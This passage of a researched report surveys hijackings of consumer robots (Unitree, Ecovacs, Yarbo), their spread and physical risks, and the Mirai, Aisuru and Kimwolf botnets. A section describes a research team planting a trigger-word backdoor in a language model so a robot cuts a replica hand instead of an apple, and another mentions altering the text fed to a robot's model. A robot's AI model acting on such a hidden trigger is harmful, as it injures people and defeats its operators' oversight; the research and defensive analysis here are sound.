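The study's abstract lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but the recorded messages the study describes contain neither. In a shorter paper on the same work, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm audio or video surveillance. They inferred that the robot could be used for spying because they had found continuously recording microphones, a camera, and software for streaming video to the cloud. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute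 CIIRC, treats the two papers as the most important public evidence on the subject but describes the contents of the messages as alleged.

The byte counts are evidence against continuous surveillance during the recording. Together they average about 2.9 kilobits per second, far too little for video and less than compressed phone speech normally needs. The study also reports transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, but these are probably momentary connection speeds. At those rates the robot would have sent more than 100 megabytes in ten minutes, roughly 500 times the recorded total.

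Some of the traffic is still unexplained. Reports every 300 seconds would account for perhaps 14 kilobytes, a small part of what the robot sent. The counts also leave out a third connection, which the chat service uses. Ten minutes of traffic from one robot cannot show what it sends during a conversation or when its owner turns on remote video.

Unitree addressed data collection in general terms in a statement on 29 September. According to Deep News, the company said its robots work offline by default and connect only after the customer sets this up and authorises it. It said the robots may then send basic information, such as the serial number and "health status", to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without permission.

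Joint positions and battery temperatures could count as health status, so much of what Mayoral-Vilches recorded fits this description. The dispute is partly about consent. Unitree appears to treat a customer's connecting the robot as authorisation, but Mayoral-Vilches found no notice explaining the reports and no way to refuse them. The two sides also disagree about where the servers are. He places both in China's network infrastructure, but the robot's settings listed one server for China and a different default for elsewhere. An independent recording from a robot sold in Europe would help settle both questions.

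### Whether an infection could spread between robots

The discoverers of both Bluetooth attacks called them wormable. Makris and Finisterre wrote that a robot infected through UniPwn could scan for others in range and take them over, creating a botnet without further human help. The example they published only restarted a robot. AHA! describes a hypothetical spread in which an attacker walks a captured robot towards others. GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability catalogue, lists UniPwn as having a proof of concept but marks it as not automatable. This may be because the attack requires Bluetooth range, so a program cannot attack thousands of distant robots from one place.

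There is better evidence for the 2026 attack. Laflamme used one G1 to attack another in the same room, which demonstrated a single step from robot to robot. The claim that the infection could continue "indefinitely", which Novel Bits repeats, is an inference from that step.

UniPwn was better suited to a worm than the 2026 attack, because the shared key opened every robot and an infected robot needed no outside help. In the 2026 attack, Unitree's cloud had to unlock a new key for each new victim, so Unitree could interrupt the spread from its own servers. Its July fix did this for the method Laflamme had shown.

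Even a flaw that works every time may not cause an outbreak. An outbreak grows only if each infected robot infects, on average, more than one other before somebody repairs it. If the average is two, one infected robot leads to two more, then four, and the tenth round adds more than a thousand. If the average is one half, 100 infected robots infect 50 others, those infect 25, and the outbreak dies out after infecting about 200 robots in total.

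An outbreak grows only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Because some attempts fail, an infected robot usually has to come within range of several vulnerable ones for that to happen. Suppose it comes within range of six others before it is repaired. If three already have the fix and the attack works on a third of the rest, it infects one on average, and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. If one more of the six had the fix, or the repair came slightly earlier, the outbreak would shrink.

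The longer a robot takes to repair, the more machines it can come within range of while infected. Makris warned that malicious software could prolong the infection by blocking new firmware without the owner knowing. Switching the robot off stops it from spreading the software while it is off, but does not necessarily remove the infection.

### Homes compared with laboratories and warehouses

A humanoid at home will usually have no other humanoid nearby. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* gives UniPwn's range as roughly 30 metres. Unitree sells its robots around the world, but even if all 5,500 were placed at random across Greater London, an area of about 1,570 square kilometres, only about one in a hundred would have another within that range, before allowing for walls. An attacker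 outside a home could still take over the robot inside, but the infection would almost certainly not spread to another robot.

That calculation leaves out the Go2, which UniPwn also affected, and robots from earlier years. Still, there would have to be far more of them before most homes had a vulnerable robot nearby. A police force with a single robot dog is also unlikely to have another one close by. Makris's concern about Nottinghamshire Police, which had begun testing a Go2, was that an attacker might hide inside that one robot.

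In a laboratory with ten G1s in one room, by contrast, the first infected robot has nine others within range, and if they all run the same old firmware, it might infect all of them in a day. According to Humanoid.guide, 74% of Unitree's 2025 humanoid sales went to universities, research bodies or individual developers. Some of those developers presumably work alone at home, but many of the robots must be in laboratories like this. Robots in the same laboratory may also share a local network, which would give an attacker a second route between them.

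An infection in a laboratory would stop spreading once it had reached all ten robots. It could reach another site only if an infected robot were taken there, perhaps for a competition, a repair or a trade fair. Mirai did not have this limit because it searched for victims over the internet. Paganini extends the risk to warehouses and campuses with dozens of robots, which is reasonable for spread within one site, but no one has tested it at that scale. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that the spread of UniPwn would depend on how operators configure and patch their robots. A warehouse could stop an outbreak quickly by updating all its robots on the same night, but dozens would be exposed if they were all left on the same old version.

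## What a hijacked robot can be used for

Strangers have used hijacked vacuums to watch and insult people in their own homes. In a 2026 test, a researcher drove a hijacked mower weighing about 100 kilograms onto a reporter who had agreed to lie in its path. Some other uses, such as attacking websites, have so far only been inferred from what the robots can do.

| Use | Against victims | In researchers' tests | Only inferred |
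|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and listening | Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 (camera) | Live video from Romo, Shark and Yarbo robots; transcripts from Eiliko | Secret surveillance over a long period |
| Harassment | Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Altered speech on a reporter's Eiliko | The same on many robots at once |
| Entry to other devices in the home | No confirmed case | Wi-Fi passwords read from Yarbo robots | Break-ins to computers or phones through a robot |
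| Physical injury or damage | No confirmed case | A Yarbo mower driven onto a reporter, blades off | Injury from spinning blades |
| Attacks on others over the internet | No confirmed case | None | Botnets that include robots |

### The Ecovacs hijackings

Before the attacks, Dennis Giese, a researcher known for hacking a Xiaomi vacuum, warned Ecovacs about a Bluetooth flaw in December 2023, according to Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*. He and Braelynn Luedtke presented fuller findings at DEF CON in August 2024. Ecovacs robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but they all used the same key, a mistake Unitree also made. Anyone with the key could gain root access to a vacuum from up to 50 metres away. Ecovacs mowers have stronger radios, and Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* puts their range at more than 100 metres.

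Giese and Luedtke also found ways to access the camera without Bluetooth. If an owner used the app on an insecure network, an attacker on the same network could intercept the login token. The video PIN did not prevent access, because only the phone app checked it. Reporters from Australia's ABC News used Giese's Bluetooth method to look through a robot's camera with its owner's permission.

The hijackings took place in May 2024, between the private warning and the DEF CON talk. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 made a noise he described as "like a broken-up radio signal" (Tom's Guide, *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*). Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) reports that he opened the app and saw that a stranger was using the live camera and the remote control.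 He took this for a glitch, changed his password and restarted the robot. Almost at once it began shouting racial slurs in front of his wife and son. He switched it off and left it in the garage.

In Los Angeles, another X2 chased a dog around a home. Five days later, a third shouted racial slurs at its owner in El Paso, Texas, according to Global News. These are the three known cases, and nobody has established how many others there were. The DEF CON talk came about three months after the attacks, so it cannot have inspired them, although Kaspersky suggests it did.

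Ecovacs investigated at the end of May and blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords leaked from other websites. The company said in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald that it had found no evidence that anyone obtained login details through "any breach of Ecovacs' systems".

Stolen passwords would explain how somebody reached homes in three distant states within a week. Bluetooth is a poor explanation, since an attacker would have had to stand near each house. But a stolen password should not have been enough to open the camera of an owner who had set a PIN. Most likely, the intruders got into the accounts with reused passwords and then exploited the weak PIN check, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, Ecovacs was right that its systems had not leaked the passwords, but its design still let the intruders see more than they should have.

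PC Gamer notes that the slurs continued after Swenson changed his password. This is only weak evidence against credential stuffing, because on some services an intruder who is already logged in can stay logged in after a password change. It is unclear whether Ecovacs' service worked this way.

Ecovacs at first declined to fix the flaws that Giese and Luedtke had presented, telling the news site TechCrunch that users "do not need to worry excessively". Giese told TechCrunch that the company's security was "really, really, really, really bad". Ecovacs published fixes after the hijackings became widely known in October. Its *Security Advisory* (2024) of 19 November lists corrected firmware for the Bluetooth flaw, model by model. On 17 December Ecovacs acknowledged that attackers could view live video without a proper PIN check, and said a new app version and a change on its servers had fixed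 this. It thanked Giese and Luedtke both times.

### Watching without being noticed

Swenson was grateful that the intruders had made so much noise. According to Kaspersky, he thought it would have been far worse if they had watched his family in secret.

Ecovacs robots play a recorded warning when the camera is on, but INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52328* (2025) describes how an attacker with access to the robot's files could delete or change that recording. The entry rates the flaw's severity at only 1.8 out of 10, which makes sense because the attacker must already have broken in. For the owner, though, the recording may be the only sign that somebody is watching. A light wired to the camera's power supply would be more reliable, since software could not use the camera without also turning on the light.

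This makes it hard to say how often intruders secretly watch people through their robots. Of the robot cases described so far, only the Ecovacs hijackings had confirmed victims, and those victims found out because the intruders wanted them to. DJI's "handful of potential exceptions" may have included other victims.

Criminals are interested in footage from hijacked cameras. Kaspersky's *How to protect your surveillance camera* mentions compromised internet cameras at tens of thousands of locations in South Korea, including karaoke rooms and gynaecology clinics. Unlike those fixed cameras, a robot vacuum can move between rooms, but it films from ankle height and cannot get past a closed door.

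Each Yarbo, an outdoor robot, has four cameras and reports its exact position, so an intruder could learn where the owner lives and perhaps when the house is empty. Andreas Makris, one of the discoverers of UniPwn, found 12 Yarbos within 3 kilometres of a major power plant. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) raises the possibility of spying on troop movements there. That is unlikely to work for most of the 12, because obstacles such as hedges would usually block the view from a knee-high camera in a garden up to 3 kilometres away.

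### The Yarbo mowers

Yarbo sells a base unit on tank treads that drives a mower, a snowblower, a leaf blower or other attachments. The base costs about $5,000. In spring 2026 Makris studied its app and firmware and found that every Yarbo had the same root password. An owner with the right skills could change it, but the next firmware update changed it back.

The robots also had a remote-access service that Yarbo had not documented. Owners could not turn it off, and it survived a factory reset, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026). It worked through a relay on the internet, so the home router did not block it. AHA! rates this flaw 7.2 out of 10, assuming the attacker needs a privileged login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) rates the shared credentials 9.8. Those credentials supply the login that the remote-access flaw requires, so the lower score is misleading on its own, as with UniPwn.

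Yarbo had intended the service for its engineers, who used it to diagnose customers' problems. The robot also restored some files if anyone deleted them. Yarbo says it designed this feature to protect important files from accidental deletion, not to provide remote access. That may well be true, but the feature also made the service hard for owners to remove.

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April. The company assured him that his robot "remains completely secure and under your exclusive control". He published his findings on 7 May without waiting for a fix, because he doubted that Yarbo would act unless it was shamed publicly. Yarbo conceded the main findings the next day and later reported that it had replaced the old root password (Yarbo, 2026).

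Hollister watched over a video link as Makris worked. Makris had a map of about 5,400 Yarbos in the United States and Europe and was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. He took over one that was mowing a field in upstate New York, and its camera view turned as he moved an on-screen joystick. Hollister does not mention the owner giving permission.

As with the Romo, the counts for this case are easy to misread. Information Age, published by the Australian Computer Society, writes that the flaw let Makris take control of more than 11,000 mowers, but that is the number he was tracking. Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) puts the same figure at 6,000. The shared password is good reason to think he could have controlled most of them, but Hollister describes him driving only two. The US cybersecurity agency CISA writes more cautiously in *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure*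 (2026) that an attacker could "potentially send operational commands to the robot fleet".

Four days after the video call, Hollister drove to the foothills of Silicon Valley to check the data. He found a Yarbo exactly where Makris's map had placed it. Its owner, Wayne Yu, and a second owner, a retired network architect named Matt Petach, each confirmed that Makris had obtained his Wi-Fi passwords.

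Petach let them use his mower for the best-known test. Hollister was alone at Petach's house, apparently near Silicon Valley and not in New York, while Makris was in Germany. Makris took over the mower both while it stood idle and while it was mowing. Then Hollister lay down, and Makris reversed the mower towards him with the blades off. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him until Makris backed it away. Hollister was not hurt, but he wrote that the experiment had been less safe than he expected. Some retellings confuse the details. Malwarebytes, for instance, wrongly says that Makris was run over by his own mower.

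In the test, one Yarbo mower driven backwards by remote control did not stop when it hit a person. Nobody tested whether it would stop when driven forwards, or whether contact would shut off the blades, so the test does not fully support Kaspersky's conclusion that the mower "completely lacks any hardwired safety features" that react to an obstacle.

The robot has a large red emergency stop button, but Makris says an attacker can send a command that releases it after someone presses it. He and Hollister did not test this, so the claim rests on his analysis of the robot. If he is right, an attacker could restart the mower while someone who had pressed the button was reaching underneath to free a trapped shoe.

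### What limits physical harm

A moving robot can injure someone by hitting, pinning or cutting them. Its kinetic energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. According to Consumer Reports, Yarbo lists the base unit's top speed as 1.34 miles an hour, or about 0.6 metres a second, which is less than half of normal walking pace. With the mower attached, the machine weighs just over 100 kilograms, so at that speed it has about 18 joules of energy, as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 1.8 metres. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at half that speed would barely nudge someone, because it has only about 0.2 joules.

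A collision with a Yarbo would bruise, but the machine is slow enough that most adults could walk away before it reached them. Being pinned is a greater danger. Yarbo advertises that the base can tow up to 3,500 pounds, and its low speed does not make it easier to push off. A small child or someone asleep on the grass might not be able to get free. An intruder could remove a speed limit set in software, but the battery and gears would still limit what the motors could do.

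A hijacked robot is most dangerous if it has blades. Yarbo's mower has two cutting discs with five blades each and cuts a strip about 50 centimetres wide. Driving slowly does little to reduce the injury once a hand or foot is under the deck. A guard that keeps feet away from the blades works even if an attacker controls the software.

The emergency stop could be just as dependable, depending on the wiring. Builders of large hobby robots discuss the options in the online thread *e-stop buttons and circuits for big robots?*. In one design, the button sends a signal directly to the motor controller. In another, a small computer reads the button and tells the motors to stop. A third adds a regular "still working" signal, and the robot stops if the signal doesn't arrive. One participant also asks about cutting the battery power.

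All of these would help if the robot's software crashed, but some protect much less than others against an intruder. An intruder with root access can keep sending the "still working" signal, and may be able to cancel a stop that a program has ordered. Running the safety functions on the separate microcontroller is better, but on some robots the main computer also installs the microcontroller's firmware, so an intruder might replace that firmware. An intruder cannot override a button that physically cuts the power to the wheels and blades and stays down until somebody releases it by hand. If Makris is right about the release command, Yarbo's button does not work that way.

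Robot mowers can be dangerous even when nobody has hijacked them. Davis (2026), in *Mova LiDAX Pro 800 Review*, found that a small mower from Mova avoided obstacles so poorly that it could be a safety hazard. Such faults also make an attack harder to recognise, because an owner whose mower drives at the dog will probably suspect a bad sensor first. Swenson made a similar mistake when he took a stranger's voice in his living room for a glitch.

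### Earlier research on robots as weapons

The idea that hackers could hurt people through robots is older than any of these cases. In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), they found nearly 50 vulnerabilities and showed working attacks on industrial robots designed to work beside people. The team cited the accidental death of a woman at a car-parts plant in Alabama, where an industrial robot had restarted, and argued that someone could cause the same thing deliberately.

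In 2018 IOActive demonstrated ransomware, malicious software that disables a machine until the owner pays, on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper humanoids. It interrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset. A shop that used a Pepper to greet customers might have paid to get it working again. The owner of a $300 vacuum would more likely buy another one. Extortion therefore seems a bigger threat to businesses than to households, unless the intruder also has embarrassing video.

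IOActive also helped develop a separate severity score for robots in 2018, because CVSS leaves out physical safety. For example, the Yarbo vulnerabilities' ratings of 7.2 and 9.8 would be no lower if the robot had no blades. In its most recent work, IOActive found with Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that an outsider could send motor commands to a Hypershell exoskeleton without logging in, and could switch off the suction that holds a HOBOT window cleaner to the glass.

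### A hidden trigger in a robot's AI model

*AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a different kind of attack, which a team at Binghamton University in New York presented in October 2026. The team planted a backdoor in a language model that turned spoken requests into lists of steps for a robot. For "cut the apple", the steps included finding the apple, putting it on a board and picking up a knife. When the request contained a trigger word, the backdoor changed the plan, and the robot cut a replica of a human hand instead of the apple.

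Makris and Azdoufal reached robots that customers had already bought, through flaws in how those robots checked passwords and permissions. The Binghamton team prepared the model themselves and did not break into anything over a network. A criminal would also have to prepare the model before the robot used it, for example by tampering with one that a maker downloads from somebody else. The attacker would then only need to get the trigger word into a request. Encryption and correct permission rules would not help, because every message would come from a legitimate user and the robot would carry out its own plan.

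The backdoor also differs from what Azdoufal did to the Eiliko, where he edited the text that the service gave to the model, not the model itself. A maker can delete such text in minutes, but a backdoor inside a model is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The Binghamton team also built a defence that uses a language model meant to catch dangerous plans before the robot acts on them.

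The experiment is good evidence that a tampered model can produce a harmful movement, but not that anyone has put such a model in a product. Vacuums and mowers that plan their routes with ordinary software have no such model to attack. The risk will grow if home robots with arms become common and their makers build them on models from outside suppliers. The hardware limits would still apply, and a robot with a weak grip could do little with a knife even if its model produced a harmful plan.

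### The home network and the internet connection

A hijacked robot is already behind the home router, and devices on a home network can often contact each other freely. An intruder could use the robot to look for a computer with shared folders, a camera with no password or a printer with old software. Makris, Kaspersky and Malwarebytes all warn of this. The risk follows from how home networks work, but none of the three reports a case in which someone got into another device through a consumer robot.

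Researchers have shown that they could read Wi-Fi passwords from the Yarbos. These are of limited use to a distant attacker, because a person has to be near the house to join its Wi-Fi, and someone who controls the robot is already on the network. A password is more useful if the attacker also knows the house's exact location, which Makris could read too, or if the owner uses the same password for other accounts.

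Petach had prepared for this by putting his mower on an isolated guest network that rejected unknown devices. The password was his publicly listed phone number. An intruder could still have driven the mower around the garden, but would have struggled to reach his computers.

Finally, a hijacked robot can be used in a botnet, which requires neither its camera nor its wheels. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) and Hollister both point out that an attacker could have added the mowers to one. Such a botnet could carry out DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. This would be technically easier than driving the mowers, because the attacker could run ordinary Linux software without understanding the motors. The owner might never notice, because the mower would still cut the grass. No one has reported that Yarbos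 were used this way.

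## Mirai and the botnets that followed it

Criminals were building botnets from household devices long before anyone hijacked a robot mower. The best known is Mirai, which appeared in August 2016 and spread through cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Within three months a Mirai botnet had cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Criminals still use Mirai's code, and in 2025 newer botnets launched attacks about 50 times as large as the one that made Mirai famous.

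Like a robot vacuum, each of these devices is a small, permanently connected computer whose owner rarely thinks about its software.

### How Mirai spread

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs Mirai's life cycle from its source code. An infected device first scanned for devices that accepted remote logins by sending short connection requests to more or less random internet addresses. When one answered, the infected device tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, most of them factory defaults.

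If a username and password worked, the infected device reported them, along with the victim's address, to a server run by the botnet's operator. A separate program then logged in, checked what kind of processor the victim had and installed the right version of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name and shut out rivals by removing their malware and closing the remote login service. It then scanned for more victims while waiting for the operator's command server to send it a target.

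Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting an infected camera removed the malware. But the camera still had its factory password, so another infected device could soon find and reinfect it.

### How large it became

Antonakakis and colleagues used a network telescope to count the infected devices. The telescope is a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that the network operator Merit monitors for stray traffic. Mirai chose addresses at random, so about one in every 840 of its scans landed there. The scans were easy to recognise because each contained a copy of the target's address where other software puts a random number. The team recorded 116.2 billion such scans in seven months, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

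Those scans came from 55.4 million addresses, but the botnet was never close to that size. Internet providers keep reassigning addresses, so one camera can appear under many of them. The team instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

The team used other data to identify the devices and learn what they did. Internet-wide surveys helped identify makes and models. Decoy devices and malware collections supplied 1,028 samples of Mirai. The internet company Akamai ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the operators' commands. Akamai and Dyn also shared addresses that had taken part in attacks, and the team checked these against the telescope's records. Google compared its own list of attacking addresses with scanning addresses that the team supplied.

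Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. It had 834 devices scanning within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The paper gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for Blaster, an earlier worm that spread between Windows computers. Mirai's growth then slowed. At the initial rate, it would have gone from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in little more than three hours.

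In September the botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, just after a new version had started exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to roughly 100,000, partly, it seems, because some network operators acted against it. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes all 600,000 infections to the list of default passwords, which overstates the passwords' role because the new version also used the router flaw.

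Most of the devices the team could identify were security cameras, digital video recorders and consumer routers. They could identify only 31.5% of the responses they collected, partly because Mirai closed the services that would have revealed a device's model. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections. The team attributes the mix of devices largely to the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers, and one maker's choice of password could add tens of thousands of cameras to the botnet.

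### The main victims

On 21 September 2016, Mirai attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who investigates cybercrime. The attack peaked at 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on his site since 2012. Akamai, which had been protecting the site, stopped protecting it, and Krebs moved it to a Google service. In a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses, 96.4% matched addresses that were scanning the network telescope.

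The French hosting company OVH was attacked in the same week, and its founder said the targets were Minecraft servers. A month later, on 21 October, another Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that ran domain name servers for other firms. Browsers could no longer look up the addresses of sites such as PayPal, Reddit and GitHub, although the sites themselves were working.

The operator who attacked Dyn was probably targeting a games company, though the attack looked like an attempt to bring down the internet. The Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to systems serving Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox and other game servers that day. Only 71% of a sample of the attacking addresses matched the network telescope's records, so other machines may have joined in.

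Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia, suffered 616 attacks, more than any other victim. Bursztein reports that Daniel Kaye, the man behind the attacks, later admitted that a rival Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000.

### How small flows add up

OVH reported a peak of 1 terabit per second from about 145,000 devices, an average of 6.9 megabits per second each. That is roughly the data rate of one high-definition video, and many home connections can upload that much without the owner noticing.

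The flows merge only near the target, so each home connection carries only its own share. A small target requires far fewer devices. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from such attacks, says that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website. Fifteen cameras sending 6.9 megabits per second each could produce that much traffic.

The victim cannot easily block the traffic by its source either, because it comes from thousands of ordinary homes in many countries, and some of the people in those homes may be the victim's customers.

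The OVH figure is uncertain. Bursztein found the number of devices plausible but the volume much higher than his team had observed in other attacks. If the attack peaked at 623 gigabits per second, as the one on Krebs did, the average per device falls to 4.3 megabits per second, and the target would still have needed exceptional protection.

### What publishing the source code changed

Three Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai. They were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that they rented out parts of the botnet and that a customer paid for the attack on Krebs's site. After the FBI questioned Jha and White, the three tried to distance themselves from Mirai by giving away its source code, which Jha posted on a criminal forum on 30 September 2016.

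Dozens of copycat botnets followed. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, although some probably had the same operator. The published code contained 46 different passwords, and the samples the researchers collected contained 371. Operators also attacked one another. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 command servers.

A copy of Mirai could grow large without improving on the original. The botnet that attacked Dyn appeared to be the largest, judging by how often infected devices looked up its servers, yet its samples showed no sign of further development. Another group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 by the same measure. Once the code was public, an operator could disrupt much of the web without being able to write such a program.

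Changing the code could also cause unintended damage. In November 2016, Kaye's version, which exploited the router flaw, knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them. Kaye said he had only wanted to add them quietly to his botnet. A German court gave him an 18-month suspended sentence.

Jha, White and Norman had meanwhile moved on to less conspicuous crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, Jha and Norman admitted to a second botnet of more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, which made money from advertisers by faking clicks. Jha also admitted to attacking the network of Rutgers University, where he had been a student.

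None of the three went to prison for Mirai. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, each man was sentenced in September 2018 to five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because the men had helped the FBI with other cases. By then, what the men did no longer had much effect on Mirai's spread, because anybody could download it.

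### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the 31.4-terabit attack

The botnet Aisuru appeared in late 2024. In May 2025 it briefly hit Krebs's site with a 6.3 Tbps attack, ten times the size of the 2016 attack, apparently as a test. By October its attacks had come close to 30 Tbps, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Most of its traffic by then came from devices on American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, while Mirai had drawn mainly on devices in South America and South-East Asia.

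Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru that infects Android devices, appeared in the same month. The security company Synthient estimated that it included at least 2 million devices. About two-thirds were cheap TV boxes, which people buy to stream video, often pirated.

The largest attack on record, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, came in November 2025. It peaked at 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds, which was too short for anyone to block it by hand. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cloudflare's systems detected and blocked it automatically.

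The number of devices that took part is unclear. If it was 2 million, each sent an average of 15.7 megabits per second, a little over twice the OVH figure. In that case, most of the growth since 2016 came from having about 14 times as many devices, and the rest came from faster connections, which the shift towards American homes may explain.

The Hacker News attributes the attack to "AISURU/Kimwolf", as if this were one botnet. In January KrebsOnSecurity (2026) said it had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity, and that different groups appeared to run the two botnets. Two months later it reported that somebody had used Aisuru to start Kimwolf. Both accounts can be true, but they leave unclear who launched the record attack.

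On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) counts more than three million infected devices across the four. Criminals had used them to issue more than 316,000 attack commands, most of them through Aisuru. The botnets' operators sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded money from their victims.

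The total of three million is uncertain. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco had estimated that Aisuru alone had between 1 and 4 million infected machines. The Chinese security company XLab saw Kimwolf at 2.7 million addresses but counted only 1.8 million devices, because addresses change and people switch their TV boxes off at night. The Justice Department's examples of infected devices are video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, but if Kimwolf still had about 2 million devices in March, TV boxes made up about 40% of the total.

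### How attackers got behind the home router

Mirai could infect only devices that it could contact from the internet, so it normally could not reach a camera behind a home router unless the owner had opened a path to it. Kimwolf's operators avoided this problem by starting from inside the home network.

They did so through residential proxies. A proxy company rents out the internet connections of ordinary households, so a customer's traffic appears to come from someone's home. This is useful to fraudsters and to companies that copy large numbers of web pages to train AI systems. The software that relays the traffic runs on a device in the home, and is often hidden in a free phone app or preinstalled on a cheap TV box. Many people don't know that they are renting out their connection.

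A proxy company is supposed to let its customers reach the internet through a home's connection but block them from reaching other devices in the home. Benjamin Brundage, a student who founded Synthient, found in late 2025 that many of the largest proxy companies did not enforce this restriction properly. Kimwolf's operators had also noticed this, and could contact devices on the home networks of millions of people through the proxy company IPIDEA. The home routers let this traffic through because it arrived over a connection that a device in the home had opened.

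The devices they found there were easy to take over. Many TV boxes and digital photo frames left the factory with a diagnostic feature still switched on, and it accepted commands from anyone on the same network without a password. The TV box that let the attackers in was often also the device they infected.

A guest can bring the proxy into the home. In an example from KrebsOnSecurity, a guest whose phone contains proxy software joins the Wi-Fi for a few days. By the time the guest leaves, the household's photo frame and TV box are infected.

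Brundage warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December. IPIDEA blamed an old testing component and said it had closed the gap, and Brundage thinks the fix worked. Before that, he had watched Kimwolf recover from a takedown of its command servers, growing from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days. A later KrebsOnSecurity article (2026) reported that other botnets had copied the method by the time of the March operation.

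This makes some robot flaws more serious than they look. Several of those found in recent years require the attacker to be on the same Wi-Fi as the robot. If a phone or TV box in the home runs badly controlled proxy software, a stranger on another continent can use it to get onto that network. A maker can no longer justify leaving out a password by saying that the home network is private.

### Attack numbers since March 2026

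The disruption did not reduce the number of attacks that Cloudflare sees. The table gives its 2026 counts of floods aimed at a victim's network connection, excluding floods of web requests. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) reports the quarterly totals. The first-quarter figure for very large attacks is Cloudflare's half-year total of 935 minus the second-quarter figure.

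| Quarter of 2026 | All network-layer attacks | Attacks above 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 million | 130 |
| Second | 13.2 million | 805 |
| Third | 18.2 million | 251 |

The total rose throughout, and in the third quarter it was about three times what it had been a year earlier. Most of these attacks are small. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) says that 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare thinks they look like the work of "booter" services, which let customers pay for an attack on a website.

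Attacks above 1 Tbps, which need far more capacity than smaller ones, fell by 69% in the third quarter. Cloudflare says this is "possibly" a result of the March operation. The Hacker News changes that to "likely", which the dates hardly support. The authorities acted near the end of the first quarter, and the number of these attacks then rose sixfold before falling to almost twice its level before the operation. The arrest of an alleged Kimwolf operator in May fits the timing somewhat better, but one quarter's drop is too little evidence to establish a cause.

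By contrast, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the German security firm Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026. The remaining attacks set new records for bandwidth and total data. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a third firm, NETSCOUT, recorded more than 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the same six months, compared with Cloudflare's total of 23.2 million.

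Each company sees only the attacks on networks it protects or monitors, which helps explain these differences. Link11's figure covers Europe, while China and the United States were the most attacked countries in Cloudflare's data. Booter customers tend to attack small websites and game servers, so a company that protects many of those will count a large number of minor attacks that another may never see.

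The companies may also differ in what they count as one attack. Akamai's decoy, for example, received about 64,000 Mirai commands, but operators often repeated the same command. Antonakakis and colleagues combined matching commands sent within 90 seconds of each other and counted 15,194 attacks. The Justice Department's 316,000 commands may likewise represent far fewer attacks.

Link11's decline and Cloudflare's increase can therefore both be accurate. Neither is a good measure of how many household devices are infected, since attackers can also use hijacked cloud servers or trick other people's servers into sending the traffic. Cloudflare found a shift towards the last method in the first half of the year.

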